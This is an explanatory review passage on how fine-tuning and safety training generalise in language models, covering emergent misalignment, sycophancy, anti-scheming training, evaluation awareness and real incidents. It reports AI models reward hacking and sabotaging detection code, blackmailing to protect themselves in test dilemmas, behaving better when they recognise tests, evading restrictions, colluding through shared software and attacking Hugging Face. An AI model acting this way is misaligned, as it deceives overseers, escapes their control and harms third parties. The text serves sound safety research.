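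After the probit transform used for image classifiers, the rates for any two topics fell close to a straight line. All five models shared roughly the same line, which accounted for at least 90% of the variation in every pair of topics. As with the image classifiers, a close fit is easier to get because the models vary widely.

A stricter test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth model's results. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's own average every time. The median score for unsafe advice was 0.67, but 7 of the 50 scores were below zero. When each model was fitted separately, one exception was OLMo-3-7B, trained on sports and tested on medicine. Its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

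Researchers often try to limit how far training spreads by restricting changes to the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and low-rank fine-tuning limits each change to a pattern that a few numbers can describe. Mukherjee and colleagues compared these methods most thoroughly on one model, where neither changed the slope by more than 0.13. The methods could reduce harm on other topics, but mostly by making the model learn less on the trained topic.

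Restricting training to the last three layers had a larger effect, lowering the slope in the same model by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. Across all five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For medical training and home-repair questions, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three.

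The table shows what this difference would mean if both lines had the same intercept, here an invented value of −0.8.

| Unsafe answers on the trained topic | On the other topic, first three layers | On the other topic, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 13% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 95% | 59% | 42% |
| 99% | 75% | 52% |

A lower slope helps only once the model has learned the trained behaviour well. Even then, the last column shows plenty of harm. Training only late layers may also limit useful learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave lower slopes on questions about other kinds of text and in other languages.

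The percentages depend heavily on the instructions used to judge the answers. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were labelled unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, while 4.3% were labelled misaligned under those from Betley and colleagues' study. The straight lines and the difference between early and late layers appeared with both sets of instructions. Comparing patterns across these studies is therefore safer than comparing their rates of harm.

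### Why flattery spreads almost completely

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with whatever the user believed. Models trained on legal or medical questions were nearly as sycophantic about finance, security and sport as about their training topic. The choice of which layers to train made little difference. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were also better than for unsafe advice, with a median score of 0.94 and no scores below zero.

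Askin and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the near-complete transfer. In the published training examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, and the assistant agrees. If the test prompts have the same form, only the topic is new. Agreeing with the user also works equally well in any subject, whereas unsafe advice about wiring differs in content from unsafe advice about insulin. The transfer may therefore reflect the similarity of the prompts more than how flattery generalises.

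### Stopping before the harm spreads

Emergent misalignment often appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps while training them on insecure code. In each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. These copies came from steps 8 to 36 of 40 and had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, with at least 90% learned in five of the seven runs.

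This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that shorter training reduces harm outside the trained task mainly because the model learns less. But both can be true when such harm is rare. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −3. A model that writes insecure code 99% of the time would then give misaligned answers to 5.4% of unrelated questions, and one that writes it 93% of the time would do so for 1.7%. A small loss on the trained task would therefore remove about two-thirds of the misaligned answers, and a test might not detect the rest.

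A model that is "not significantly more misaligned" may still behave badly. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, an early copy of one of the two consistently misaligned models behaved much like the fully trained version. An early copy of the other was no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

Early stopping worked much less well with medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of 39% of the task, and no copy learned 90% of it without becoming significantly misaligned. We would expect this if behaviour spreads first to the questions nearest the training data.

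Companies that offer fine-tuning may not let customers test copies of a model saved partway through training. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default value. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, and the gap between its alignment score and the secure-code model's fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment increased as the model fitted the training data better. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate during training on risky financial advice, but found none that clearly reduced misalignment for the same fit. They tested these schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still work.

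### Does the model acquire a bad persona?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that fine-tuning gives the model a malicious persona, a consistent character that affects its answers on every subject. Text written by people contains many such characters, and the model has already learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning may therefore make the model act like a malicious person in general more easily than it can make the model harmful only when writing code.

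Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations during harmless answers from its average activations during harmful ones. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model more misaligned, and removing it made the model less misaligned. In models trained on different kinds of bad advice, the differences pointed in very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In later work, the same group found that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than misalignment limited to one subject.

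Li and colleagues also found similar directions across advice datasets, but not between advice and code. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. If all misaligned models shared a single direction, both removals should have reduced the rate.

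Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with original models that they had told to be evil. In all four models tested, the fine-tuned versions' answers became less harmful with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation for the models told to be evil was −0.08. The researchers concluded that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona.

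But the correlation varied widely around that average of −0.08. In one model told to be evil it was −0.66, slightly stronger than in the fine-tuned version of the same model, and in another it was +0.69. So a prompted persona can produce the same pattern as fine-tuning, at least in one model. A persona account could also allow for a gradient, because a prompt that resembles the training data might bring out the learned character more strongly.

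Finding a direction that switches misalignment on doesn't show that the model has a persona. Askin and colleagues found such a direction in their artificial worlds, and in one world adding it reduced the share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. A "misaligned" answer there was just a different item from a sequence of symbols, so the direction can't have represented an evil character.

Other experiments by Askin and colleagues are harder to explain by the content of the training data alone. They trained student models to match the probabilities that a misaligned teacher gave to each possible next piece of text. The students began as copies of the same original model and trained only on the teacher's answers to maths problems. Their rate of misaligned answers still rose from the original model's 7% to about 32%, while the teachers' rate was 83%. Students trained on a broader set of ordinary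 questions, with harmful answers filtered out, reached about 72%. The data clearly affected how misaligned the students became, but harmful examples weren't necessary, so something more general than bad advice on a particular subject must have passed from teacher to student.

Fine-tuning might also simply erase earlier safety training. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started with better alignment scores lost more, although they also had further to fall. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions, which had no safety training. On the larger question sets, the two tended to do badly on the same questions, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Erasure alone can't explain why training on insecure code did more damage than training on secure code, or why misalignment was usually highest on the task used in training.

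Misalignment is easier to reverse than to spread. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of topic and task. Almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, even when it differed from the one that had caused the misalignment. A few thousand good examples may have been enough to restore the effects of the original safety training because that training covered a wide range of subjects.

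The best explanation probably combines these accounts. Fine-tuning seems to change something broad enough to affect behaviour on unrelated subjects, but the training examples strongly influence where the change appears. "Persona" is a reasonable name for this broad change if it means only that several kinds of bad behaviour tend to appear together, not that the model has become equally malicious everywhere.

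### Comparison with animal gradients

In both pigeons and fine-tuned language models, a trained response generally weakens as inputs become less like the training. In animals and models, the effect also depends on which dimension changes. Lashley's rats coped better with a change in size than with a rotation, and misalignment usually persists better through a change of topic than a change of task. Some inputs also get a stronger response for reasons unrelated to their similarity to the training. Rats spent more time near longer panels, and models give more harmful answers to prompts that provide more opportunity for them.

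Li and colleagues' measure of distance avoids the circularity that threatens most psychological spaces, because it comes from activations recorded before the harmful training.

The results don't test Shepard's law, because a rank correlation of −1 would fit an exponential curve, a straight line or a sudden drop equally well. The averages could also hide a mixture of harmless and extremely harmful answers, much as the medians for Migler's rats hid two separate habits.

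The larger difference is in what counts as the response. A peck at a yellower light is the same action as a peck at the training light, and equipment can count both. Insecure code and a threat with a gun share no words or actions, and they count as the same response only because researchers, or the models they use as judges, classify both as harmful behaviour. A different definition of harm could therefore change how far the training seems to have spread, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

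## Whether safety training holds in new settings and in use

Developers hope that good behaviour spreads beyond its training examples as readily as harmful behaviour can. They can train a model to act honestly in thousands of situations, but users will put it in many others, some of them nothing like those in training.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied whether safety training holds in new settings. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote principles against deception and trained the models to reason from them before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments,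 that differed greatly from the training.

The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These rates come from situations designed to elicit covert actions, so they don't measure how often either model would deceive someone in ordinary use.

Schoen and colleagues also tried the method on a model that they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model mostly stopped pursuing it, but they still found misbehaviour when they searched harder. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

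### Cheating that spread

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

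When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways that it had not been trained to. Asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about appearing safer than it was in about half of its answers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The bad behaviour spread as it does in emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, but it started with cheating on ordinary coding tasks instead of a dataset of harmful answers.

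MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training with chat prompts. It behaved well on tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. More varied safety training worked better.

Describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt also helped. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a control experiment, where training on insecure code did not cause misalignment if the user wanted the code for a security class. A plausible explanation of both results is that a model with permission to cheat can learn to do so without also learning to defy its instructions, though neither experiment proves this.

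Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating themselves, their rates don't show how often ordinary training leads to sabotage.

### From chat to agentic tasks

Anthropic had found a similar gap between chat and agentic tasks in its Claude 4 models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Their three main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged each copy's rate of misbehaviour over the tests. They measured the amount of data in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

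| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the model's values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | not given | 19% |

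The examples in the second row all showed the model refusing an opportunity very similar to those in the test, but they had surprisingly little effect. Answers that explained the reasons for behaving well worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of near copies, even though they contained no tools and the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. For the final rewrite, a model revised each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

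So the training data that looked most like the test were not the most effective. But the advice examples were still related to the test, because they were also about people who could get what they wanted by breaking rules or evading oversight.

Training on the near copies lowered the rate on the three dilemmas but did not improve the model's behaviour on a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did better on an older version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways too, but a company that looked only at the blackmail test would have badly misjudged how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in other situations.

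When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat training, misbehaviour on the agentic tests fell substantially, even though the tools were no help with the users' requests. The earlier models may have behaved worse on agentic tasks than in chat partly because they had learned to behave well only when a prompt looked like a chat.

### A graded test of good and bad examples

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measured how the effect of training changed with distance from the training data. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini that had completed its initial training on general text. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and another on 230,000 about systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received further training on mathematics, coding and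 other reasoning tasks, but no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples behaving best. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. On chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

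The effect faded with distance, like the response on a generalisation gradient. But the chat results suggest that the documents also had an effect regardless of whether their examples were good or bad. OpenAI suggests that reading so much about AI safety made the subject more prominent to the model. Each condition had only one copy of the model, so some of the smaller differences may have come from chance in training.

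Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic researchers also found that, after training on a description of its intended behaviour, a model could learn from simple one-question chats to behave better in complex agentic tasks.

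The companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. OpenAI's documents each described a choice in a fictional scenario, while Anthropic's described more fully the character the model should have. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Documents may work better as preparation for safety training than as a substitute for it.

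### Tasks that last for hours

A task can also be new because it is much longer than those in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only on their internal messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on the website.

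OpenAI's usual tests before deployment had not caught such failures, and the company paused internal access to the model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training this ability kept the model's behaviour within bounds for longer. A model that would follow a rule at the start of a task can therefore lose track of it and break it later. Forgetting can't explain every failure, because in another case the model wrote openly that it was getting around a security check.

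### When the model recognises a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to how well it will behave in use. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A pigeon's responses may also change during a test as it learns that food no longer comes, but a language model can recognise a test from the first prompt because it has read about similar tests.

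Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the model could recognise many tests when asked directly, but it doesn't show that the model usually makes this distinction without being asked.

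Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. According to its 2025 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor. The model probably recognised tests more often than that, since it could do so without writing it down.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which introduced the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour.

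If it did, though, training could improve a score without improving the model. Suppose that a model misbehaves at those two rates and recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then

0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% = 16%.

If further training teaches the model to recognise 95% of tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate of bad behaviour falls to 9%, but the model behaves just as badly as before in situations it takes to be real.

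Schoen and colleagues had better evidence of cause and effect, because they changed what the models' reasoning contained about being in a test. The models took fewer covert actions when made aware of a test and more when made unaware of it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic similarly suppressed activation patterns associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose in some of its tests. These interventions are useful but imperfect, because changing a model's reasoning or activations may affect more than its belief about the test.

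Another approach is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has a model write a new final reply. The researchers pick conversations that tend to produce deception, so the rate of deception in the test isn't the rate in ordinary use.

Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real internet during a misconfigured evaluation. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the model had correctly worked out that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A model trained to behave well only in situations it considers real could therefore do serious harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

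### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a practice program by a specified route. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared software and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

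About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks could not be solved by permitted means. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed with an answer they had already worked out by cheating.

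METR had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The tools labelled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents, with some agents given more than one label. METR concluded that understanding the scorer was probably the main motive. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more weight on the search for solutions.

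Neither account of the motives is certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, produced the labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. An agent's written reasons may also leave out some of what influenced its actions.

The models had learned to recognise forbidden actions, but in this setting they seldom refrained from them. The agents could generally tell that the attack was outside their task, and many wrote as much. Among the exceptions, one agent refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried.

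### How much an incident can prove

The incident is strong evidence that models can behave this way even when no researcher has written a scenario to provoke them. The models attacked a real company, and the attack had real consequences. However, it took place during an evaluation with safeguards switched off, so it is not an example of how these models behave for ordinary customers.

It also gives no reliable estimate of how common the behaviour is. METR studied transcripts from agents that had used the message board, not a random sample of all the agents. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But these agents were reading and sometimes taking orders from one another's messages, so their choices were not independent, and a single persuasive message could have affected hundreds of them.

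No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But the test is new, and the result could also depend partly on whether the model recognises the test.

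When OpenAI searched past training for the cause, it found cases where models had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Both behaviours became more common over the course of training runs that contributed to the research model. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment makes it more believable that such rewards could lead to wider misbehaviour. But OpenAI had no comparison model trained without those rewards, and other things the model learned, such as persistence, could have contributed. METR did not investigate the training and could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

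It is also unclear how new the situation was to the model. OpenAI says that the message board took the models outside their usual training distribution, because they had trained to work together through an official tool. But it also reports that agents improvised ways to communicate during training and were rewarded for it. The research model had trained while an earlier unofficial message board existed. Attacking a real company was probably new to it, but using shared software to get help from other agents may have been familiar. If so, that part of the incident shows a trained habit reappearing in a familiar kind of setting rather than a failure to generalise.

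Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These cases make it less likely that the behaviour is limited to one model or company, but all four happened with cyber safeguards switched off. Companies can only report the incidents they notice, so published cases can't establish how often such incidents occur.

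Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security task that has no permitted solution. OpenAI likewise turned the failures of its long-running model into tests, and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in later use. Such tests are most informative when kept separate from training. If a company trains its next model on close copies of them, a good score may reveal as little about the model's behaviour in other situations as Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the blackmail test did.
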